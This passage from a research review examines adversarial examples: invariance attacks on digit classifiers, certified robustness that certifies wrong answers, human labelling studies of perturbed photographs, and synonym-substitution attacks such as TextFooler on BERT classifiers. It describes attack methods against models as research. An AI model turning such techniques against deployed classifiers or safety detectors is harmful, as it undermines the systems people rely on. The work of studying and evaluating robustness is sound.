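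For L0, which counts changed pixels, the algorithm groups the pixels that differ by more than 0.5 into clusters and tries every combination of clusters. For example, turning an 8 into a 3 requires erasing only the strokes that close its left side. The algorithm then scores the candidates with a generative model of digits, which halves the number of changed pixels on average. Successful images differ from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels.

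One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the bound.

### What people saw

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a class other than the original. Labellers agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

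| Attack | Images that changed class |
|---|---|
| About 26 pixels changed, automated | 55% |
| Max-norm 0.3, automated | 21% |
| Max-norm 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Max-norm 0.4, automated | 37% |
| Max-norm 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The counts behind the automated rates are not fully consistent. For the L0 attack, the 2020 paper reports 55 images with agreement on a new class, 34 with agreement on the old one and 18 with no agreement, a total of 107 for 100 images. The 2019 paper reports the same rates of 55% and 21%, but also reports that only 48 and 14 images reached the 70% threshold. The published rates may therefore include images for which the new class was the most common answer but fell short of the threshold.

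All these rates probably underestimate how many digits can change class, because an attempt can fail even when such a perturbation exists. At 0.4, the algorithm missed most of the changes that a person using an image editor could find.

If 26% of digits can change class within 0.3, a classifier that always agreed with people would have a robust accuracy of at most 74%, because the usual formula counts it as wrong when it correctly changes its answer. With a sample of 50, this maximum could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 84%. At 0.4, the maximum would be about 12%. Tramèr and colleagues' adversarially trained networks scored 92% at 0.3 and 90% at 0.4.

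### A valid certificate for a wrong answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained digit classifiers whose robustness they could prove. Their method replaces each pixel with the interval of values that the bound allows and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit in the network can take. A second, tighter calculation helps during training. For an image with label *y*, the aim is a lower limit on the margin between *y* and every other class *j*:

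$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big[f_y(x+\delta)-f_j(x+\delta)\big].$$

Here *f*<sub>y</sub> and *f*<sub>j</sub> are the network's scores for the two classes. If the lower limit is positive for every *j*, the classifier provably assigns *y* to every image in the ball. The label *y* comes from the unaltered image, and the calculation does not depend on what the perturbed images look like.

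Tramèr and colleagues tested one of these classifiers, which had a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of their 100 automated images at that bound. It agreed with people on 63% of those images according to the paper's detailed results, or 60% according to the introduction. It agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-made images, about the same as random guessing. A classifier that always gave the original label would score about the same on both sets, since 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones had changed class.

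If 87% of digits have a certificate at 0.4 and 88% can change class within 0.4, then at least 75% (87 + 88 − 100) fall into both groups. Because the proof is correct, the model must give a wrong answer on some image that people can read within 0.4 of each of those digits.

The same calculation gives a less dramatic result at the usual bound of 0.3. Zhang and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of about 93% at this bound, and 26% of digits were changed to another class by hand, so at least 19% of digits have a certificate for a wrong answer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), like other recent work on certified training, still tests MNIST classifiers at 0.1 and 0.3.

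Certificates for text have a similar limit. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) considers detectors of unsafe prompts and measures a perturbation by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it changes. If changing two critical tokens makes a prompt harmless, a certificate can cover at most one changed token without requiring the detector to give a wrong answer.

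### Whether robust training makes the problem worse

Tramèr and colleagues also compared several networks on the automatically generated images that had changed class. The table shows how often each network agreed with people.

| Network | L0 images | Max-norm 0.3 | Max-norm 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, a robust design that uses black-and-white pixels | 47% | 0% | 8% |

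Binary-ABS has a measured robust accuracy of 60% at a bound of 0.4, but it misclassifies 92% of these images at the same bound. The ordinary network does worse at 0.3 than at 0.4 because a smaller change is less likely to alter its answer.

The column for 0.3 is based on about 21 images, and the comparison depends on which ordinary network serves as the baseline. In the 2019 paper, the baseline also scored 0% on the max-norm images. Better evidence comes from networks of one design that Tramèr and colleagues trained at bounds from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training bound, the less often the network agreed with people. The unwanted invariance also extended beyond the training bound, where little robustness remained. A network trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% against ordinary attacks at 0.3, but it was more likely than an undefended network to miss class changes of that size.

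Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same trade-off with a small network. Adversarial training with a bound of 0.3 raised its robust accuracy from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered its accuracy on Tramèr and colleagues' hand-made images from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both ordinary adversarial examples and 500 invariance examples gave 79.0% robust accuracy and 71.0% accuracy on the hand-made images.

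The invariance examples needed human labels. When Rauter and colleagues retrained an ordinary network on 500 automatically generated images with labels supplied by the algorithm, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. Accuracy fell only to 95.0% when they instead labeled each image with the most common answer from ten people.

### Why no single bound avoids both failures

Suppose that *x*<sub>2</sub> is the nearest image to *x* with a different true class, at the class-change distance ε\*(*x*). If the norm disagrees with the labelling oracle around *x*, some other image *x*<sub>1</sub> has the same class as *x* but is farther away than *x*<sub>2</sub>. Tramèr and colleagues then consider two choices of bound:

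- **Below ε\*(*x*).** The ball leaves out *x*<sub>1</sub>, so a classifier can have perfect robust accuracy and still get *x*<sub>1</sub> wrong.
- **At or above ε\*(*x*).** The ball contains *x*<sub>2</sub>, so a classifier that is robust throughout the ball must get *x*<sub>2</sub> wrong.

The argument applies to a single image, so it still holds if every image has its own bound. But a bound that is too large is worse than one that is too small, because it requires the classifier to make a mistake, while a bound that is too small only leaves untested some mistakes that the classifier may not make.

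The 2019 paper shows both kinds of error in one classifier, on a task where the true classes are known. Each point lies on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier predicts which one. It uses the point's distance from the centre but leaves ten coordinates out of the calculation, which has little effect on random points. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by enlarging only those ten coordinates. The Euclidean perturbation is about 0.7, and the classifier still outputs "inner". An attacker can also move a point along the outer sphere, enlarging the ten ignored coordinates and shrinking the rest, until the classifier wrongly outputs "inner". A test that checks only for changed outputs finds no errors when it starts from points on the inner sphere.

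A distance that agreed with the oracle on every image would remove the dilemma, but by Tramèr and colleagues' lemma, building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Conversely, a perfect classifier would yield such a distance, equal to 0 between images with the same label and 1 between all others. Any bound between 0 and 1 would then allow exactly the label-preserving perturbations, but using it would require the classifier that researchers are trying to build. The lemma covers only distances that agree with the oracle on every possible image, so it does not rule out an imperfect distance that works better than the usual norms near real photographs.

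Theorists can also keep the perturbation ball and restrict which attacks within it count, as Suggala and colleagues do. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) counts only perturbations that leave the true model's score exactly unchanged. This condition is stricter than leaving the label unchanged, so the resulting error is a lower bound on a classifier's vulnerability to label-preserving perturbations. Standard robust error is an upper bound.

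### Overly robust features

The certified digit classifier does well on ordinary test images even though it ignores real changes of class, partly because the data set contains no counterexamples. In a sample of 10,000 MNIST digits, the closest two from different classes are 0.88 apart, so the balls of radius 0.4 around them don't overlap. The digits are also centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so even an endless supply of them might never include the half-grey ones that people read differently.

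This explains how a network can fit its training images, but not why it also succeeds on new ones. Tramèr and colleagues argue that success on new images requires the data to contain overly robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in the data set and survive large perturbations but do not determine the true class. Their example is the number of pixels above 0.5, which predicts 8s fairly well in MNIST and barely changes under noise of 0.4. This number is presumably a poor predictor of 8s in handwriting generally.

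They make the idea exact with a small model. The true class *z* is +1 or −1, and the oracle reads it from the sign of one feature, *x*<sub>1</sub> = *z*/2. A perturbation below 0.5 can't change that sign. Another feature, *x*<sub>2</sub>, equals *z* with probability

$$\frac{1+1/k}{2}$$

and −*z* otherwise. In the world at large, *k* might be 100, so *x*<sub>2</sub> matches the class only 50.5% of the time. Collecting and cleaning a data set removes unusual cases, which the model represents by a *k* just above 1. At *k* = 1.1 the match rises to 95.5%.

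A classifier that uses only the sign of *x*<sub>2</sub> is then about 95% accurate on the data set, even under perturbations of 0.99, because *x*<sub>2</sub> is always 1 or −1. But a perturbation slightly above 0.5 can reverse *x*<sub>1</sub> and the true class without changing the classifier's output. Robust training at 0.99 favours this classifier over one that uses *x*<sub>1</sub>.

Randomising *x*<sub>2</sub> during training would remove the shortcut. For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues approximated this by rotating and shifting the digits before perturbing them. This made high robust accuracy at large bounds harder to reach. The networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large bounds still did worse than an undefended network.

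### From digits to photographs

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because, in 2020, it was the only image data set on which networks could withstand large perturbations. They expected the trade-off to appear on other data sets once networks became more robust. Bunzel reports that robust accuracy on ImageNet has since reached 64% at 4/255, but that bound (about 0.016) is far smaller than 0.3.

Networks that classify photographs fail to detect some changes of class. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, moved an image step by step towards a target from another class, removing the part of each step that would change the network's confidence. A goose became what people would call a Scottish terrier, while the network remained highly confident that it was a goose. The method worked on ordinary and adversarially trained networks,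 but it doesn't limit the total change, so it doesn't test any bound.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) instead requires a large change. On CIFAR-10, a network kept its correct labels under perturbations with a Euclidean norm of about 16, while an independent network's accuracy fell to 48.5%. Adversarial training did not prevent this. But the images become coloured noise rather than another object, so most have no true class and are not invariance examples in Tramèr and colleagues' sense. The human test had only five participants.

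Tramèr and colleagues' paper includes two edited ImageNet photographs. A goldfinch becomes a pineapple at a Euclidean norm of 19, and a hermit crab becomes a strawberry at 22. In the 2019 paper, removing a tennis ball takes a perturbation of 23.2, while an imperceptible change to the same photograph measures 24.3. The tennis ball is a weaker example because the original photograph also contained a strawberry, so its class was already ambiguous.

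These edits are much larger than the usual bounds allow. A common Euclidean bound for adversarial training on ImageNet is 3.0, less than a sixth of 19. The max-norm bound of 4/255 also excludes the edits, since a perturbation of norm 19 on a 224 by 224 colour image must change at least one value by about 12.5/255. The photographs show that the Euclidean norm does not match human judgment, but they do not show that a bound of 3.0 is too large.

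Pasting in an object is also an inefficient way to change a class. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used an adversarially trained network to find perturbations to change what people see. At a norm of 30, less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet images (130), about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original class. When the perturbation was aimed at a particular class, people chose that class about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. The 60% is better evidence of a class change than the 90%, because participants had to pick one of nine animal groups even if they recognised nothing. The effect on their choices passed 10% at a norm of about 9, three times the common training bound.

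Under the max-norm, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a perturbation of 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet bound, makes a cat look like a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. In the CIFAR-10 work they cite, perturbations of 25/255, about three times the usual bound, reliably mislead people. On MNIST, the gap between the usual bound and a class change is much smaller, since the bound of 0.3 is close to the point where balls around images of different classes meet. The certificate's flaw also applies to photographs at any bound that allows a class change, but the rates of 26% and 88% for digits do not.

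## Experiments in which people label perturbed images

Tramèr and colleagues designed their digits to change class. Most attacks are designed only to fool a classifier, so researchers have to test separately how people label the resulting images. In published tests, the results range from a barely measurable effect on people's answers to people labeling only 3% of the images correctly. The perturbations differed between these tests, but so did the questions and the time people had to answer.

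### Designing a test of the bound

A study could estimate the size at which perturbations start to change the true class as follows:

1. Perturb a few hundred images at several sizes, such as 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps of 1/255.
2. Ask several people to name the class of each image, with no time limit and with "none of these" as an option. Nobody should see two versions of the same image, because they might remember the first.
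3. Include unperturbed images, since people mislabel some of those too, and images with random noise of the same size. If the noise causes just as many errors, the attack has merely hidden the object.
4. Fix an agreement rule in advance. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, required 70% of labellers to agree on a new class.

The result is a curve showing the share of images that change class at each perturbation size, after subtracting the error rate in the controls. Researchers can then choose the largest bound at which that share is acceptably low. None of the studies in this section takes all four steps.

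Experiments in which people label perturbed images can show that a bound on perturbation size is too large. They are weaker evidence that a bound is safe, because a perturbation of the same size that people didn't see might still change the class.

The answer options also affect the result. Suppose that a share *p* of people recognise the object and the rest guess among *k* options. Their accuracy *a* is then

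$$a=p+\frac{1-p}{k},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{ka-1}{k-1}.$$

If people who don't recognise the object guess at random, an accuracy of 64% means that about 60% recognised it when there were ten options, but only 28% when there were two. Without a "none of these" option, people also have to assign a class to images that no longer have one.

### Brief viewing

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people ImageNet photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a rapid series of random high-contrast patterns. In each session, people chose between two classes (cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage). At this speed, people make mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a small effect from a perturbation is easier to measure.

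The perturbations had a max-norm of 32/255, eight times the usual ImageNet bound. The researchers optimised them against ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that imitates the blur of human peripheral vision. As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which keeps its size and general appearance but misaligns it with the picture. On two networks not used to create the perturbations, the flipped versions changed fewer than 1.5% of predictions, while the unflipped ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

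The perturbations also affected people in the cat-and-dog task, where 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on perturbed photographs than on unaltered ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate on them than on the flipped control. For what appears to be the same experiment, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that properly placed perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control (95% confidence interval).

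In another test, Elsayed and colleagues gave people only wrong answers to choose from. People might see an aeroplane with a perturbation of 40/255 aimed at "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted class more than half the time, so the perturbation did more than hide the object. But because nobody could answer "aeroplane", this test can't show whether the true class had changed.

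Elsayed and colleagues argue that the perturbation generally had not changed the true class, because people with unlimited time still see the original object. The true class depends on competent judges, and a person who sees a picture for only a fifteenth of a second is not a competent judge. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat-and-dog task without a time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the control, so people still usually gave the original class. These averages could mean that every photograph confused a few people or that a few photographs changed class for nearly everyone. To tell which, researchers would have to set a level of agreement that counts as a change of class and apply it to each image.

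### A small bias with unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested smaller perturbations, from 2/255 to 16/255. They showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked a question such as which looked more like a cat. In one experiment, the photograph did not show a cat, and one version had a perturbation aimed at "cat" while the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. In another, the two versions had perturbations aimed at different wrong classes, such as "sheep" and "chair".

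Each of the three experiments had nearly 400 participants. On average, participants chose the version that networks also favoured more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 points in the other two. This bias grew with the size of the perturbation.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of such choices, gives an idea of how small this effect is. Suppose that each image produces an impression of how cat-like it is, with random variation of standard deviation σ, and that the perturbation raises the average impression by Δ. People then choose the perturbed version with probability

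$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right),$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. A choice rate of 56% corresponds to a Δ of about 0.21σ. The perturbation therefore shifts the impression by only about a fifth of its ordinary variation. Someone can consistently find one picture of a truck slightly more cat-like than another without ever calling it a cat, so these experiments provide no evidence that a bound of 16/255, or even 2/255, changes the true class.

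The choice of question has also led to a dispute about whether people's perception of adversarial images matches the labels networks give them. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could reliably predict those labels for a wide range of images, including patterns like television static, but this is a different task from saying what an image shows. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that much of the agreement depended on which answers people could choose from. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When the researchers controlled for the answer options and the choice of images, agreement fell almost to chance.

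### Equal norms, different answers

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether images that are close in an Lp-norm also look alike to people. They asked 399 people recruited online to label 25 images each, choosing from ten classes, and did not limit viewing to a brief flash. Each participant saw one of three kinds of image: unaltered, perturbed to fool only a network, or perturbed to mislead both a network and people. The two kinds of perturbation were about the same size.

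For the digits, one of the researchers made the second kind by hand in an image editor. For CIFAR-10, an algorithm made them by lowering the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how well the structure of two images matches. The algorithm raised SSIM to make the perturbations meant to fool only a network.

| Images and size of perturbation | Unaltered | Aimed at the network only | Aimed at people too |
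|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4% to 5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, max-norm 0.1 (25.5/255) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The table shows how often people gave the original class. The two CIFAR-10 rows are the clearest evidence from human labels that a perturbation's direction matters as well as its size. At a Euclidean norm of 6, changing only the direction lowered that rate from 89% to 57%.

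People rated their confidence from one to five. Their ratings for the edited digits averaged 4.19, close to the 4.47 for unaltered digits, which suggests that they clearly saw a different digit. For the CIFAR-10 images perturbed to change people's labels, average confidence fell from above 4.3 to about 3, probably because many of the images had become hard to recognise instead of turning into something else. The 36% accuracy on these images therefore doesn't mean that 64% of them moved into another class.

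Both CIFAR-10 bounds are also much larger than the usual ones. A Euclidean norm of 6 is twelve times RobustBench's bound. Risse and colleagues found two CIFAR-10 images of different classes only 3.61 apart, so a bound of 6 would be too large for those two images, however people labeled the others. The max-norm bound of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues note that lower limits might make it impossible to mislead people.

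### Distances based on human perception

Sharif and colleagues considered replacing the norms with SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and tends to agree with people's ratings of image quality. But SSIM gets some simple cases wrong. A picture of a horse scored only 0.36 against a slightly rotated and shifted copy, although the horse was still easy to recognise. A portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another person's face but only 0.87 against a noisy copy, so any SSIM limit that allows the noisy copy also allows the other face.

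Other distances are fitted directly to human judgments. The best known is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which passes two images through a trained network and compares the network's internal responses. To set the weight of each response, its developers showed people an original image and two distorted versions, asked which version was closer to the original, and chose weights that predicted the answers.

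These judgments are about similarity, not class. Two pictures of a 3 can look less alike than a 3 and an 8 that differ by one short stroke. Because a network calculates the distance, an attacker may also be able to find images that the network wrongly places close together. Near ordinary photographs, a distance like this could still work better than a norm, but researchers would have to choose a bound and check it with a labelling study too.

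Sharif and colleagues also considered giving each image its own limit, which would require an automatic method or a person to set each limit. They warn that combining several imperfect measures does not necessarily help, because requiring an image to pass all of them can exclude harmless changes, and requiring it to pass only one can let in harmful changes.

### CIFAR-10 at the usual bound

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the standard bound of 8/255. They trained a network that reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10, the highest at the time, and then examined the 2,629 of the 10,000 test images that it misclassified under attack. Three members of the research team labelled each perturbed image and then its unperturbed version, rating their confidence as high or low each time. GPT-4,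 an AI model that can interpret images, also labelled the perturbed images.

The three people correctly labelled an average of about 64% of the perturbed images, and GPT-4 correctly labelled 44%. Assuming people would also recognise the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

The perturbations account for only part of the 9.5-point shortfall. The network had misclassified 632 of the images before any attack, and some of those are probably difficult for people too. Bartoldson and colleagues report that people's accuracy on the 2,629 images was 25% lower with the perturbations than without them. If they mean 25 percentage points, the perturbations account for about 6.6 points of the shortfall, and images that were already unclear account for the other 3.

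Bartoldson and colleagues also judged each image individually, calling it valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. The rule is lenient, since one confident labeller is enough even if the other three disagree. Even if all four labellers guessed at random, about 5% of images would get at least two correct answers.

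In 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The study calls these images deceptive. Many seem to have changed true class, such as a horse that had come to look like a dog. The other invalid images were ambiguous, with no clear object. About 2.8% of the test set was therefore deceptive at 8/255, and another 4.4% was ambiguous.

The experiment had no random-noise control, so some of the ambiguous images may simply have been degraded. Noise is less likely to explain the deceptive images, because it would rarely lead several people to the same wrong answer as the network. The bigger weakness is that all three labellers belonged to the research team, and the deceptive category depends on what two or three of them saw. The researchers put some of the images in an online quiz so that other people could add to the evidence.

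They also found that the weaker attacks used in training can create such images. One training image looked like something between a horse and a dog, but adversarial training would still have taught the network to classify it as a horse.

### The highest meaningful robust accuracy

If the original label is not valid for 7.3% of the images after the attack, a classifier that always agreed with people could score at most about 92.7%. That figure is slightly too low to the extent that some images were already unclear before the attack. It could also be much too high, because the perturbations were designed to fool one network. An attack on a classifier that labeled images exactly as people do would search for perturbations that mislead people, and might find them for many of the 7,371 images that nobody in the study looked at. Bartoldson and colleagues also caution that their human accuracy does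 not show how well people would do under an attack aimed at them.

Yang and colleagues showed that higher scores are possible, using a network that had access to the test images. Such scores would be misleading, because to get them a classifier has to keep labeling an image "horse" when people see a dog.

The best robust accuracy in Bunzel's July 2026 survey of RobustBench is 75.28%, only 1.6 points above Bartoldson and colleagues' network and about 15 points below the human estimate of 90.46%. Wu, Song and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported 74.97% with a different type of network. Invalid images account for 28% of the 2,629 errors by Bartoldson and colleagues' network, and the rest are the network's own mistakes. Excluding invalid images raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate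 to 96.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar limit without using human labels. They trained networks with different numbers of parameters *N* on different numbers of synthetic images *D*, and fitted the loss on attacked test images with the formula

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow, which leaves *E*. With perfect synthetic data, *E* was 0.48. The researchers' conversion from loss to accuracy gives a limit of 89.8%, very close to the human figure. But a second formula, which fitted a wider range of data, gave an *E* of 0.52, which converts to 86.8%. The match may be partly a coincidence, especially since the formulas describe only one training method.

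### Perturbations made with robust networks

Attacks on robust networks tend to change what people see more than attacks on ordinary networks do. Patterns that look like noise to people can fool an ordinary network, but many of them don't work on an adversarially trained one, so the attack has to alter shapes and textures that people also use. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this by starting from random noise and changing it until a network assigns it to a class with high confidence. The result still looks like noise when the network is ordinary, but some results are recognisable horses, dogs and deer when the network has a robust accuracy of 71%.

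A bound that seemed safe when researchers attacked ordinary networks may therefore become unsafe as classifiers improve, even though it allows the same perturbations. Salvatore and colleagues still write in 2026 that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool humans, although the 18 networks they compare include Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo also used a robust network to generate the ImageNet perturbations that changed people's answers. The effect on people's choices exceeded 10% only at a Euclidean norm of about 9, equivalent to changing every value by 6/255. Perturbations of that size exceed the usual max-norm bound of 4/255, so the experiment doesn't show that people's answers change within that bound.

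The human tests from 2026 also have not settled how large a perturbation can be before an image's true class changes. Borji's test was very small, and the election security experts judged whether a change was visible, which is weak evidence of whether the class changed.

### Bounds set by inspection

Some researchers set their limits by looking at a few examples themselves. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, wanted to compare classifiers over a range of bounds instead of at a single one. Their measure is the average accuracy from zero up to a maximum size:

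$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\text{accuracy}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon .$$

One paper used two maximum perturbation sizes for CIFAR-10, 16/255 and 30/255. The researchers judged that perturbations become visible above 16/255 and that people can no longer recognise the class above 30/255. They illustrated both limits with example images but did not run a labelling study. They used the same limits for CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

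Labelling studies suggest that both limits, 16/255 and 30/255, are too high. Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid images at 8/255. At 25.5/255, Sharif and colleagues' participants recognised only 36% of the images meant to mislead them, but 79% of those meant to mislead only a network. Someone who inspected only the second kind could easily conclude that 30/255 was about right. The upper limit is too high even without considering human judgment, because it exceeds 27/255, the size at which the same perturbed image can be within range of two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels.

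## Experiments in which people judge perturbed text

People can't see a change of 1/255 to a pixel, but a careful reader can see even the smallest change to a text, which replaces, adds or deletes a character. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that indistinguishable changes have no clear counterpart in text. Most attacks on text classifiers therefore try to preserve the meaning.

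The review "This is the best film of the year" stays positive if "best" is replaced with "finest", but becomes negative if it is replaced with "worst". Both edits change one word and have a character edit distance of 3, which is the number of letters that must be replaced, inserted or deleted. Any limit on either count that allows "finest" therefore allows "worst". The goldfinch and the pineapple showed the same problem for the Euclidean norm, but only at a size far above the usual bounds. The class-change distance in this review is a single word, so a limit on changed words could guarantee the class only by forbidding every substitution.

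### What attacks use instead of ε

Most of the human studies concern attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler, which ranks the words in a text by their importance to the classifier and replaces them until the classifier's answer changes. They reported that the edits preserve the meaning and the class that people assign. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) had made a similar claim for an earlier attack, GeneticAttack.

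Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four attacks on BERT, a language model that researchers often train further as a text classifier. The attacks had very different limits:

| Attack | Source of replacement words | Further limits |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest word vectors | word similarity at least 0.5, sentence similarity at least 0.878 |
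| PWWS | synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database | none |
| BERT-Attack | 48 words that BERT predicts for the position | sentence similarity at least 0.2, at most 40% of words changed |
| BAE | 50 words that BERT predicts for the position | sentence similarity at least 0.936 |

A limit on the share of changed words applies regardless of which words change. BERT-Attack is allowed to replace up to eight words in a 20-word review, although replacing one can be enough to reverse the review's verdict.

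Word similarity is usually the cosine of the angle θ between two word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. If both vectors *u* and *v* have length 1, then

$$\|u-v\|_2^2=2-2\cos\theta .$$

A minimum similarity of 0.5 therefore allows every word within a Euclidean distance of 1, and a minimum of 0.9 allows every word within 0.45. The allowed words again lie in a ball with a fixed radius, but in a space of word vectors instead of pixels.

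TextFooler uses "counter-fitted" word vectors, adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. These should keep "worst" away from "best", but each word has the same vector in every sentence, so a substitute can match the wrong sense of a word. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changes a film review's "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike", which takes "ride" literally.

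To measure sentence similarity, a program called an encoder turns each whole text into a vector. This takes context into account, but a high similarity does not guarantee the same meaning. BAE has the strictest limit on sentence similarity of the four attacks, yet people gave its substitutions the lowest ratings. It uses BERT to propose words that fit the position, and BERT can propose "worst" in place of "best".

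How an attack applies its limit also matters. Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler compared each new version of a text with the previous one instead of the original. A similarity of 0.878 corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees, so three steps could in principle turn the sentence vector by 86 degrees, leaving almost no similarity to the original. When they compared every version with the original, TextFooler's success rate on news articles fell from 85% to 25%.

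Grammar checkers detect a different kind of error from a change in meaning. Morris and colleagues ran one on the edited texts and found that 50% of TextFooler's and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals. But an edit can change the meaning and still be grammatical, as in "the worst film of the year", and many ungrammatical sentences keep their meaning. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, call the usual meaning and grammar checks "highly insufficient" for detecting invalid edits.

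### Thresholds based on people's ratings

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose stricter limits for TextFooler. They showed online workers an original text and its edited version, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. Ten people rated each pair from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"). The researchers required an average of 4, but TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

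They then set the thresholds in two steps:

1. People rated pairs of single words, and the researchers chose a minimum word similarity of 0.9 from the average ratings at each level of similarity.
2. With that limit in place, the researchers generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. People rated 100 texts at each threshold and on average agreed that the meaning was preserved at 0.98.

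The sentence threshold can't be compared directly with TextFooler's original 0.878, because the two figures come from different encoders. The researchers also added a grammar checker and ran the stricter attack against BERT classifiers.

| Data set | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, stricter limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
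| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (single sentences from film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The attack's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The word threshold had the largest effect. The attack succeeded 53% to 87% of the time without it, compared with 23% to 45% without the sentence threshold. Removing the grammar checker raised the success rate by less than two points.

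When Morris and colleagues gave GeneticAttack and TextFooler the same limits on MR, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often. Its success rate was 95.0% with the loose limits, compared with 91.1% for TextFooler, and 12.0% with the strict limits, compared with 10.6%. Loose limits had also made TextFooler look like the better search method.

These results show that most of TextFooler's success depended on its loose limits, but not that every excluded edit changed the true class. In one sample, TextFooler changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", which damages a favourable review. In another, it changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which hardly affects the verdict. Under the stricter limits, the attack failed on both reviews. Hauser and colleagues raise the related objection that a cut-off based on average ratings excludes lower-similarity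 substitutions that people considered valid.

A perturbation can preserve a text's meaning and still change its true class. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct class.

### How often people see a different class

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 kinds of attack to five language tasks to build a benchmark called AdvGLUE. Five trained online workers chose a class for each automatically edited text that had passed the automatic filters. The researchers kept a text only if at least four workers chose its original class.

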